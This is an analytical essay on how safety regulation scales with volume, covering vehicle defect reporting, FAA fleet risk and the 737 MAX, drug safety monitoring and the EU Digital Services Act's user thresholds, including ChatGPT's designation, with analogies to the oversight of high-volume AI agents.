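American carmakers must also regularly send NHTSA data that may reveal a defect before anyone has identified it. Congress created this early-warning system in 2000, after deaths involving Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. The fuller reports, due every quarter, cover claims about deaths and injuries, along with the numbers of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims for each model. They also include production figures, which NHTSA can use to calculate rates.

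Manufacturers owe these fuller reports only if they produce enough vehicles. In 2009 NHTSA raised the threshold for cars and other light vehicles from 500 to 5,000 a year, counting the current year and the two before it. Smaller manufacturers still have to report any claim or notice that a defect in their vehicles caused a death. The threshold for buses is only 100 a year, which makes sense because one bus can carry dozens of people.

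This arrangement would suit AI agents in some ways. Small producers would avoid most of the paperwork but would still have to report the most serious events, and the threshold would be lower for agents that could do more damage at once. But counting units sold works for cars because most people drive roughly similar distances. One copy of an AI agent may act 10,000 times a year and another a billion times, so the number of copies is a very poor measure of the risk, and a threshold for agents would have to count their actions instead.

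### Risk per flight and risk across a fleet

Aviation regulators already count use as well as units. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a safety problem in a type of airliner, its engineers estimate both individual risk and fleet risk. Individual risk is the chance, per hour of flight, that a person on board will die. Fleet risk is the total harm expected from all the affected aircraft over a period, such as the rest of their service lives. Either risk may justify corrective action.

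The FAA needs to consider both the risk to each passenger and the expected number of crashes across the fleet, because one can be low when the other is too high. Suppose a fault causes one fatal crash in 10 million flights, and each aircraft makes 1,500 flights a year. A fleet of ten would crash about once in 670 years, but a fleet of 5,000 would crash about once every 16 months, even though the risk to each passenger is equally small in both. Now suppose a single aircraft flies 100 times a year with a fault that causes a crash once in 10,000 flights. The expected total is only one crash in a century, but the risk on each flight is 1,000 times higher than in the first example, and nobody should have to accept it.

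The FAA applied this method to the Boeing 737 MAX after a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the software could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, or one crash every two or three years over a service life of 30 to 45 years. The estimate assumed that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault.

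The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. The public learned of the estimate only that December, when a congressional committee released it.

The estimate was probably far too low. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service that winter, so if the 15 estimated crashes were spread evenly over the life of the full fleet, the chance of one between December and March was only about 1%. One crash in that period can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it strongly suggests that crews were less able to cope than the FAA had assumed. Multiplying by volume gave a large total, but that total depended on a doubtful error rate.

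The MAX also shows why a lifetime total can't determine how urgently a regulator should act. The projected fifteen crashes over several decades were a compelling reason to correct the software, but the danger over the next few months depended on how many aircraft were flying and how quickly Boeing could finish the correction. An AI agent's volume can change much faster than the size of an airline fleet. Salesforce's count of agent tasks rose by 80% in three months, so a risk estimate for such agents could be out of date within a quarter.

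Compensation and recall treat volume differently because they serve different purposes. A court awards damages for an injury that has already happened, and the victim's loss is the same whether the manufacturer sold a hundred units or a million. A regulator deciding on a recall has to estimate how many more people the product will injure, which requires knowing how many units are still in use.

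## How drug safety monitoring responds to the number of patients

A company usually tests a new drug on no more than a few thousand people before it goes on sale, and millions may then take it. Drug regulators have therefore had to decide how monitoring should change as the number of users grows. They measure use as exposure, meaning how many people used a drug and for how long. Exposure is the denominator in a drug's rate of harm, much as the number of outputs is for an AI agent.

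### What approval trials miss

An international guideline on drugs for long-term use calls for testing them in 1,000 to 1,500 patients before approval, with at least 300 treated for six months and 100 for a year. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013) found that about 80% of new EU medicines for chronic use met these minimums. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) looked at new medicines of all types and found that about half of those the EU approved between 2011 and 2023 had been given to fewer than 1,000 patients before approval.

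A simple calculation shows what such a trial can miss. Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, and a trial of n patients finds no harm at all. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, so the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible value of p is the one at which a trial without any harm would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

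When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 people, but warns that "no events" means little unless the researchers looked thoroughly and for long enough.

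The rule also gives the number of patients needed to find a rare harm. A trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000. With 1,000 patients, the chance is about 10%.

Monitoring can find a case of harm without showing that the drug caused it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group of that size, so they added a comparison group of patients who had not taken the drug.

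Trial patients also differ from the people who later use a drug. The National Academies' *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) explains that companies choose trial patients to make the data clearer and the tests more efficient. A trial may therefore reveal little about a harm that mostly affects people with several illnesses, however many healthier patients it includes.

### Wider use spreads harm and reveals it

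As more patients take a drug that is already on sale, the harm it causes and the chance of discovering that harm both increase. The table is based on an assumed rate of harm of 1 patient in 10,000.

| Patients | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

In practice regulators need more patients than this, because doctors don't report every case. If doctors report one case in ten, 30,000 patients will probably produce no reports, and regulators need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of at least one.

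A drug with 30,000 new patients a month would reach 300,000 patients in ten months, while a drug for a rare disease with 500 new patients a year would take 600 years. Each patient faces the same risk with either drug, but reports are unlikely to reveal it for the rare-disease drug. A monitoring duty that depended only on total expected harm would therefore require the least effort for drugs with few patients, even though doctors know the least about them.

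### From a case report to a safety signal

Monitoring after approval starts with individual case reports. A patient, relative, doctor or manufacturer who suspects that a drug has caused harm sends a description to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Drug and Biologics Safety Surveillance Best Practice Statement* notes that these reports can reveal problems too rare for trials to detect, though they may lack important details.

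The regulator also needs an estimate of exposure. The FDA can estimate it from health care data through its Sentinel system. Sentinel Initiative's *Duration of Follow Up for New Molecular Entities Approved in 2022* describes how often five data partners' patients received 37 new drugs. In Europe, companies supply the exposure figures. The European Medicines Agency asks for the number of patients and the length of treatment in its *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), but acknowledges that such data are often difficult to obtain and validate. Exposure is often measured in patient-years. A thousand people who take a drug for a year and 2,000 who take it for six months both amount to 1,000 patient-years.

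The next step is signal detection, the search for harms that appear more often than expected. In an example published by the National Academies, a company receives 30 reports of strokes among people taking a drug. Whether that is more than expected depends on how many people took the drug and how common strokes are without it. The drug company GSK uses disproportionality analysis, which compares reports about one drug with reports about others. If strokes made up 6% of all reports about this drug but only 2% of reports about other drugs, the difference would be a signal. The method doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug, but it can't measure the risk. A signal may also reflect who takes the drug, since patients with heart disease have more strokes whatever drug they take.

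A signal is only a reason to investigate. Under the EMA's note, the company must consider evidence such as how soon the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient resumed. The company may then reject the signal or classify the harm as a potential or an identified risk. If the evidence is still unclear after a further review, one reason to keep investigating is that many people use the drug.

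### Why raw report counts mislead

According to FDA guidance, the number of reports is not a reliable measure of how often a harm occurs. The number of patients who took the drug is uncertain, many cases go unreported, and media coverage of a problem leads people to report it more often.

Suppose drug A has 2 million users and 200 reports of liver damage, while drug B has 20,000 users and 20 reports. Drug A looks ten times worse by the number of reports, but drug B looks ten times worse per user, with one report per 1,000 users compared with one per 10,000 for A. If doctors report 5% of the cases for A and 50% for B, perhaps because B has been in the news, then both drugs harm 1 user in 500. A regulator needs to know the number of users and the share of cases that people report, and usually has only a rough idea of that share.

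For this reason, regulators do not let companies use reporting rates to describe how common a side effect is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if a side effect appeared only after approval, official guidance favours the rule of three, which sets an upper limit on its frequency based on the number of patients in the trials. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, especially if the trials were small. If 300 patients took part and none had the side effect, the upper limit is 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in 50,000.

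Many reports of harm from a widely used drug may still be a false alarm. *FAERS 2026* (2026), a guide to the FDA's report database by the software vendor IntuitionLabs, describes a link suspected in 2023 between suicidal thoughts and GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss. An analysis of 91 trials with 107,910 patients did not confirm the link.

### Periodic reports in the European Union

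Companies that sell drugs in the EU must also review all the evidence at set times, in a periodic safety update report. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) describes the report's purpose as a critical analysis of the drug's risks and benefits. The company must submit the report within 70 days of the end of the period it covers, or within 90 days if that period is longer than a year. Companies must send urgent safety news to regulators without waiting for the next report.

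Each report gives exposure for the latest interval and for the drug's whole time on the market. The interval figure makes recent changes easier to see. Suppose a company knew of 10 cases of a harm in the first 100,000 patient-years, and then learned of 10 more in an interval of only 20,000. The interval rate is one case per 2,000 patient-years, five times the earlier rate. The increase might be due to a faulty batch, a new group of patients or just more publicity. The cumulative rate, one case per 6,000 patient-years, partly hides that change. But the cumulative figure is better for a very rare harm, which may not appear at all in a single interval.

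The standard cycle in EU law calls for a safety report every six months at first, then every year, then every three years. The interval therefore depends on a drug's age, not on how many people use it. But EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a legally binding list, which the agency updates monthly, can set a different interval for each active substance.

The criteria for that list include the size of the safety database and exposure to the drug. Regulators must also consider whether the drug is new, whether children or pregnant women are likely to take it even though few studies have included them, and whether people may misuse it. Another criterion is a significant change, such as approval for a new disease that brings in more patients. The guideline gives no number of users at which the interval must shorten.

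Generic drugs, which are copies of established ones, are normally exempt from periodic reports, even though some have a huge number of users. This exemption makes sense if the reports are mainly meant to reduce uncertainty. The ten-millionth patient to take an old painkiller adds to its total harm, but regulators learn very little from that patient. Regulators can still demand reports on a generic if a concern arises, and its maker must keep watching for new risks.

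The EU also assesses reports on the same active substance together, even if different companies sell it. A similar rule would help with an AI agent that many retailers use, since each retailer may see too few errors to notice a pattern.

### Rofecoxib and the size of a small risk

The rule of three is of little use when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. According to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*, the drug left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, and the case led to public demands for better detection. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one patient have a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug.

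The decisive evidence came from a trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people. Those taking the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, while those on the placebo had 0.78. That is roughly one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. Americans had filled about 107 million prescriptions for the drug. If each lasted a month, that would be 8.9 million patient-years of use and, at the trial's rates, about 64,000 extra events.

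Published estimates of the harm varied widely. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the risks found in a study of patients in California implied about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks from Merck's trials, he put the number between 88,000 and 139,000. Graham and colleagues gave nearly the same range for serious coronary heart disease in a 2005 article in *The Lancet*.

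Merck and senior FDA officials disputed these projections. The higher figures relied partly on a trial in which patients on a high dose of rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group, which would make part of the difference a benefit of naproxen rather than harm from rofecoxib. The placebo trial weakened this explanation, because patients on rofecoxib had nearly twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes of patients on placebo. But patients in both trials may have had a different underlying risk from people who took the drug in ordinary practice, which would make any projection uncertain.

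The main difficulty was estimating the added risk, not counting prescriptions. Graham's highest figure was five times the lowest largely because the two were based on different assumed increases in risk. Even the lowest is a very large number of injuries and would have justified an expensive study of heart risk years earlier, although the drug's effect on any one patient was hard to see. For a drug with 1,000 users, the same added risk would mean about seven extra events a year, and a study of those users would probably have been too small to detect them.

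### The 10,000-user trigger

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, recommended that the FDA review all new data on each new drug within five years of approval. The FDA began trying this on five drugs in January 2007, as its report *Postmarketing Safety Evaluation of New Molecular Entities* (2009) describes. Before the results were in, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in September 2007, which required the agency to review each newly approved drug 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later.

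There was a good case for such reviews. When the FDA began publishing summaries of them in 2010, it explained that unknown side effects may emerge once a larger and more varied population takes a drug. FDAnews' *FDA Postmarket Pilot Finds Safety Signals in Four of Five Drugs* (2009) also reported that the pilot programme had identified safety issues that routine evaluation had missed, and had led to changes in drug labels.

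The programme gave less support for a trigger based on the number of users. SRA's *NME postmarketing safety reviews are labour-intensive, US FDA finds* reports that the reviews identified 22 issues and took more than 1,000 staff hours, or over 200 hours per drug. Review time did not correlate strongly with how widely people used the drug. The Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Post-market Safety Reviews Of NMEs Find Timing May Not Be Everything* reports that, in early results, drugs with more years on the market gave more useful data, and that the number of patients might also matter. Five drugs are too few to settle either point.

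Because of the words "whichever came later", the number of users could delay a drug's review but never bring it forward. A drug with a million users in its first year still had to wait until 18 months for its review. By then, a harm affecting 1 user in 10,000 would have injured at least 100 people. A drug with 500 new users a year would have waited 20 years.

If Congress had chosen whichever came first, the popular drug would have had its review within a few days of reaching 10,000 users, and the rare-disease drug would have had one at 18 months. But an early review has little data to draw on. The rare-disease drug would have had only 750 users at 18 months, enough to probably reveal a harm affecting 1 in 250, but not a rarer one. Even 10,000 users are enough only for harms affecting about 1 in 3,300, assuming that someone reports every case.

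FDA's *Postmarket Drug and Biologic Safety Evaluations* lists 23 reviews completed from April to September 2017, the last two quarters it covers. Fifteen found no new safety issue. Of the other eight, two had led to label changes, five were still under evaluation and one required no action. The FDA had approved two of the 23 drugs in 2010, seven years earlier. The list gives no reason for the delay, but both drugs were for fairly small groups of patients, one for advanced prostate cancer and the other for organ transplants. The cancer drug was among the eight with a possible new safety issue.

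In December 2016, Congress dropped the trigger in the 21st Century Cures Act (*114th Congress Public Law 255*), which replaced the reviews with a duty to publish best practices for safety surveillance. The FDA welcomed the change. It called the reviews "largely redundant" to its existing monitoring and an inefficient use of resources, and noted that many drugs for rare diseases never reached 10,000 users. It now adjusts its monitoring to factors such as how long a drug has been on the market, how novel its mechanism is, which patients take it and how close a useful dose is to a dangerous one.

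The FDA's claim of redundancy deserves some caution, because the agency was describing work it no longer wanted to do. In 2009, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had reported that the FDA was struggling to keep up with its growing safety monitoring workload. The trial programme had also found problems that routine monitoring had missed. But routine monitoring improved over the following years, and the published results do not show how many of the programme's later findings routine monitoring would have made anyway. The criticism of the threshold is more convincing, because a rule that never applies to many of the least understood drugs is a poor way to discover unknown risks.

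### Did the 2007 law speed up safety action?

The 2007 law gave the FDA other powers, including the power to require new studies after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined all 560 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. It looked for the first serious safety action on each, such as a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) or a public safety communication. By the end of 2024 the FDA had taken such action on 130 of them, or 23%.

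Among drugs approved before the law took effect, 20.7% had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards. After adjusting for the types of drug, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in the time to the first action. Their best estimate was that the time fell by 60%, but it could have fallen by 85% or risen by 7%, so the study doesn't show that the law had no effect. Among drugs that did have an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. That comparison leaves out every drug without an early action, so it is weaker evidence of a general improvement. The study also can't isolate the effect of the 10,000-user trigger, because the same law changed many other things.

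Among drugs approved since late 2013, the time to the first safety action was about eight times as long for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as for others, although the plausible range was 2.4 to 28 times. One possible reason is that harm takes longer to notice when few people take a drug. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* also suggests that small numbers of users probably hide long-term harms. Another possible reason is that regulators tolerate more risk when patients have a serious disease and few alternatives.

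A study of cancer drugs does not contradict this when safety actions are counted the same way. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 drugs had a later safety action, although 45 of the 52 were orphan drugs. But most of those actions were ordinary new warnings, which Doernberg and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication, the same share as among the 560.

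### Population size in special risk programmes

For some dangerous drugs, the FDA requires a special programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. It may require doctors to have special training, pharmacies to obtain certification, or patients to have regular laboratory tests. The US Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* tells the agency to consider six factors when it decides whether a new drug needs one:

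- the estimated number of people likely to use it
- the seriousness of the disease
- the expected benefit
- the length of treatment
- the seriousness of known or possible side effects, and how common such events are anyway
- whether its active ingredient is new

The statute lists the number of users first among the six factors for deciding whether a drug needs a safety programme. FDA's guidance on those factors, *REMS* (2019), lists it last and discusses it in only two sentences, mainly about patients who may take the drug for unapproved uses. The guidance also states that no single factor determines whether a programme is needed. A rare side effect can be enough if it is severe.

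The FDA gives the number of patients so little attention partly because a drug's total benefits and total risks both rise with that number. A REMS is meant to ensure that the benefits exceed the risks, and if 1,000 patients each gain more than they risk, so will a million similar patients. The number of patients also doesn't affect whether a laboratory test for every patient is worth its cost, just as the volume of an AI system's output doesn't affect whether a human check on every output is worth its cost.

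Unapproved uses are different because they change the average patient. Suppose a drug for severe arthritis becomes popular for ordinary back pain. The new users face the same side effects but gain less, so the risks may outweigh the benefits for them even if the drug is still worthwhile for the original group. Growth in users matters here as a sign that people are using the drug for something else. Similarly, an AI agent's error rate may rise if a retailer starts using it for untested tasks, and a sudden jump in volume would be a reason to check for this.

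Wide use can also count against a programme, because the FDA considers the burden on patients and the health care system, including how many doctors are likely to prescribe the drug and how experienced they are. Training 200 specialists is much easier than training 200,000 family doctors. Once a programme exists, the law sets a minimum timetable for assessing it, normally at 18 months, three years and in the seventh year, regardless of how many patients take the drug.

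### Changing models and uncertain counts

A drug's active ingredient stays the same, so ten years of patient records remain evidence about the drug on sale today. AI models change much more often. By OpenAI's estimate, its October 2025 update sharply cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations, but another update could raise an error rate. Records from an earlier version may then be misleading. If the retailer with 10 million actions a year received a new model every month, each version would take about 830,000 actions and cause about eight of the year's 100 expected errors. The smallest retailer's model would take about 830 actions per version and almost certainly make no errors.

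In the EU, a significant change to a drug can shorten the interval between its safety reports. A similar rule for AI could restart frequent reporting after a major update, as part of the post-market monitoring that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. But someone would have to decide which updates count as major, and a small change in a model's training may have unexpected effects.

Patients are also easier to count than agent actions, because there is little doubt about what one patient is. When an agent closes an account, it may look up the customer, check the balance, change the record and send an email. One company might count this as one action and another as four. Counting four would quadruple the volume and cut the error rate per action to a quarter. Total expected harm would be the same, but a threshold of 1 million actions could apply to the second company and not to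 the first. Once a regulator has defined an action, though, software can log every one, which would give a much more exact count than drug companies can usually provide of their patients.

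## How content moderation law responds to the number of users

European regulators base an online service's obligations on how many users it has. These services moderate content, which means deciding which posts, accounts and advertisements to remove, restrict or leave alone. Large platforms make these decisions about as fast as the busiest AI agents act. *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examines 353 million decisions that eight large social media platforms reported to a public EU database in its first 100 days, or about 41 a second.

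The database exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law from 2022. The DSA gives users rights over individual moderation decisions and places further duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

### Rights over each decision

If a platform suspends a seller's account because it thinks one of the seller's posts was illegal or broke its terms, it must tell the seller which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision (Council of the European Union, 2022). Every company that stores content for its users must give this explanation, even a forum with three employees.

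The seller then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Software may help handle the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the outcome. A seller who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the seller little or nothing. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the seller can still go to court.

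The rules on complaints and out-of-court disputes do not apply to small firms, which the EU defines as having fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A firm that outgrows this definition has another 12 months before the rules apply. But a platform with 45 million users loses the exemption even if it has only ten employees. The AI Act's relief for small companies does not end when use reaches a certain level.

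The number of posts matters in a few of the rules. A platform doesn't have to explain why it removed "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. It must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material, and when deciding whom to suspend, it must consider both the number of illegal posts and their share of the user's total posts. Ten illegal posts out of 12 therefore count more heavily against a user than ten out of 10,000. Platforms must also publish yearly figures on the complaints they received, the decisions they reversed and the possible error rate of their automated tools.

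### The 45 million threshold

The figure of 45 million is about 10% of the EU's population. The European Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. A service counts the people who see its content at least once a month, with or without an account, and averages the result over six months. Where possible, it should count someone who uses both its website and its app as one person. It may leave out bots that it can recognise without tracking people.

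The DSA's preamble justifies the threshold on the grounds that very large services may cause risks to society that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones. It calls 10% of the population an "operational threshold" but doesn't explain why these risks should begin there. Any numerical threshold would treat some similar services differently, since a service with 44 million users is unlikely to be much safer than one with 46 million.

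Above the user threshold, a company must look for systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being.

| Duty | Who owes it | What adds to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each restriction | Any service that stores users' content | More restrictions |
| Handle complaints and outside disputes | Online platforms, except small firms | More users who object |
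| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users | New features and new risks |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | The same very large services | A more complex service |
| Give approved researchers access to data | The same very large services | More requests |

The list of duties is nearly the same for every platform or search engine above the threshold. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the gaming platform Roblox has 46.6 million monthly users in the EU and Google Search has 364 million. The DSA requires measures to be proportionate to the risks, so Google's may have to be stronger. The Commission charges each company a yearly supervision fee based partly on its number of users, up to a maximum of 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

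### How ChatGPT crossed the threshold

Search engines and platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous count. OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million in October 2025, and the count for the six months to March 2026 was 159.1 million.

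The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was now a "Very Large Online Search Engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, or "by January 2027". That is about 15 months after OpenAI first reported a number above the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026, 54% more than the count of October 2025.

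### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that ChatGPT fits this definition, because it searches the web and the law does not require a list of links. The European Commission took a similar view, describing ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that can answer questions "including by searching the web".

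The DSA is difficult to apply to ChatGPT mainly because ChatGPT also writes its own text. In Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), the media lawyer Tobias Mast considers the classification reasonable but points out that the EU designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, so some provisions fit chatbots badly.

The alternative was to call ChatGPT an online platform, like Facebook. Stan (2026) warns in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this could have helped OpenAI avoid liability, because platforms are usually not liable for content their users upload. Treating a chatbot as a platform would suggest its answers come from someone else. The search label doesn't fully remove that problem, since the DSA's definition of a search engine also begins with "an intermediary service".

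The search engine label also affects individual rights. The rules on complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement bind online platforms but not search engines, so someone ChatGPT falsely accuses of a crime gains no new right to complain under them. OpenAI does offer a form for reporting illegal content, but the designation adds duties about the whole service and changes little for the person accused.

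### Does the designation cover conversations?

The 159.1 million people counted used ChatGPT's search feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) stress in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these people are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU. MLex reported that a group of EU lawmakers had asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two.

Stan, citing Politico, describes a narrow reading in which a request for the names of the candidates in a local election would fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for might not. There is some precedent for counting only part of an app. The Commission designated WhatsApp because its public Channels feature had 51.7 million users, and Snapchat because of its social network, not its private messages.

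Vermeulen and Lemoine think a broader reading is possible. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "its related systems", and the chat function may be one of these. The Commission's statement supports this reading to some extent, because in it the Commission claims power to investigate related systems and lists mental well-being among the risks. The broader reading is also more sensible, since one model can answer both kinds of question and a user may not notice when it searches the web. But Mast noted in early September that the Commission had not yet published its decision, and the courts may make the final decision.

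The answer matters because the conversations about suicide that OpenAI counted in 2025 are among the most serious risks of ChatGPT, and many of them probably involve no web search.

### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

OpenAI must complete its first assessment of systemic risks by the time the new duties begin, and then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects the pre-launch assessments to matter more for AI than for older services, because developers update their models so often.

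OpenAI must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, it must also set up a compliance department separate from its other operations. OpenAI also has to give approved researchers data about systemic risks and publish a searchable archive of the advertisements it began showing European users in August.

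The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not publicly challenged the designation when the Commission announced it.

### Single posts or error rates?

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues that lawmakers pay too much attention to individual moderation decisions. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), Douek reasons that a platform making millions of decisions a day will inevitably make mistakes, so its real choice is how many to make and of which kind.

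In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1 million new posts a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. It can run its filter on either of two settings.

| Filter setting | Illegal posts removed | Lawful posts removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 90% of illegal posts and 1% of lawful ones | 900 | 9,990 |
| Loose: catches 60% of illegal posts and 0.1% of lawful ones | 600 | 999 |

The strict setting removes 300 more illegal posts a day, but also about 9,000 more lawful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the illegal posts are and how much the lawful ones matter to their authors. An appeal over one post can't settle the question, because each setting will produce some decisions that look foolish when viewed alone.

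In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic sent many of its human moderators home, YouTube chose to rely more on software. It removed about 11 million videos in three months, roughly twice the usual number. Users appealed against some 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed about half of these, compared with about a quarter in normal times. The appeals helped the users who made them but covered only about 3% of the removals, and the best way to prevent the other mistakes was to change how YouTube used its software.

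In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek wants regulators to examine how a platform organises its moderation, including who inside the company can interfere with decisions, how it checks the quality of those decisions and what it must disclose about its plans and results. More appeals would not provide this information, because the users who appeal are not a random sample of those affected.

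Defenders of individual redress reply that a low error rate does not help a seller whose account the platform has wrongly suspended. They also have some evidence that redress improves later decisions. In *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement* (2022), Fiala and Husovec ran a laboratory experiment that imitated the removal of online content. When participants playing content creators could take disputes to an outside body under a suitable fee structure, those playing platforms removed less lawful content and made more accurate decisions. Real platforms have far more cases and stronger commercial pressures, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

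According to the European Commission, outside dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Hundreds of users therefore had a justified complaint that the platform's own procedures had failed to resolve. The error rate across all moderation decisions is probably lower than 52%, because people mostly dispute decisions that they have good reason to think mistaken. The disputes are also few compared with the millions of decisions that platforms make every day, which supports Douek's point that appeals reveal little about moderation as a whole.

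Redress can be affordable even for a high-throughput agent. The largest retailer's agent harms 10,000 customers a year. Suppose they all complain, along with 90,000 customers whom the agent treated correctly. If employees earning $20 an hour spend ten minutes on each complaint, handling them costs about $330,000 a year, compared with $170 million for the 17-cent check on every action. But complaints come only after the harm, and some victims never notice the error, so a retailer should offer a complaint procedure and measure its error rate separately. The DSA similarly combines complaints for individuals with published error rates and audits for the system as a whole.

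### British and German thresholds

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a service's duties depend on what people can do on it as well as how many use it. Under regulations from 2025, a service falls into Category 1, which has the most duties, if it recommends content to its users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK, about half the population. If users can also forward or share other people's posts, the threshold is 7 million. Search engines fall into Category 2A above 7 million users, and services with direct messages fall into Category 2B above 3 million. The lower threshold for services with sharing makes sense because a harmful post can spread further on them.

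Campaigners wanted Category 1 to include small but dangerous sites, such as forums that encourage suicide. Parliament amended the law to make that possible, but the government's regulations still require a minimum number of users. However, the Act's basic duties on illegal content apply to services of any size. In April 2025, the regulator, Ofcom, opened its first investigation of an individual service under these duties, and that service was a suicide forum.

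Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the DSA largely replaced in 2024, based its obligations on complaints as well as users. It applied to social networks with at least 2 million registered users in Germany. These networks generally had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish reports every six months.

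The complaint numbers were hard to compare. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported 886 complaints, while YouTube reported about 215,000 and Twitter about 265,000. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special form, which was harder to find than its ordinary reporting button. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. A company with an AI agent could keep its complaint numbers low in the same way, so complaints would be a poor trigger for further duties.

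### The case against regulating by size

Eric Goldman and Jess Miers criticise thresholds like these in *Regulating Internet Services by Size* (2021). They accept that size can sometimes be a sensible basis for a rule, but argue that legislators often define it badly, that companies will change their behaviour to stay below the threshold, and that the burden falls hardest on companies just above it.

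The first problem soon arose under the DSA. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the sale of other sellers' goods makes it an online platform. It had reported more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of sales. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando because the company could not show which users had seen only its own goods. The court also rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation.

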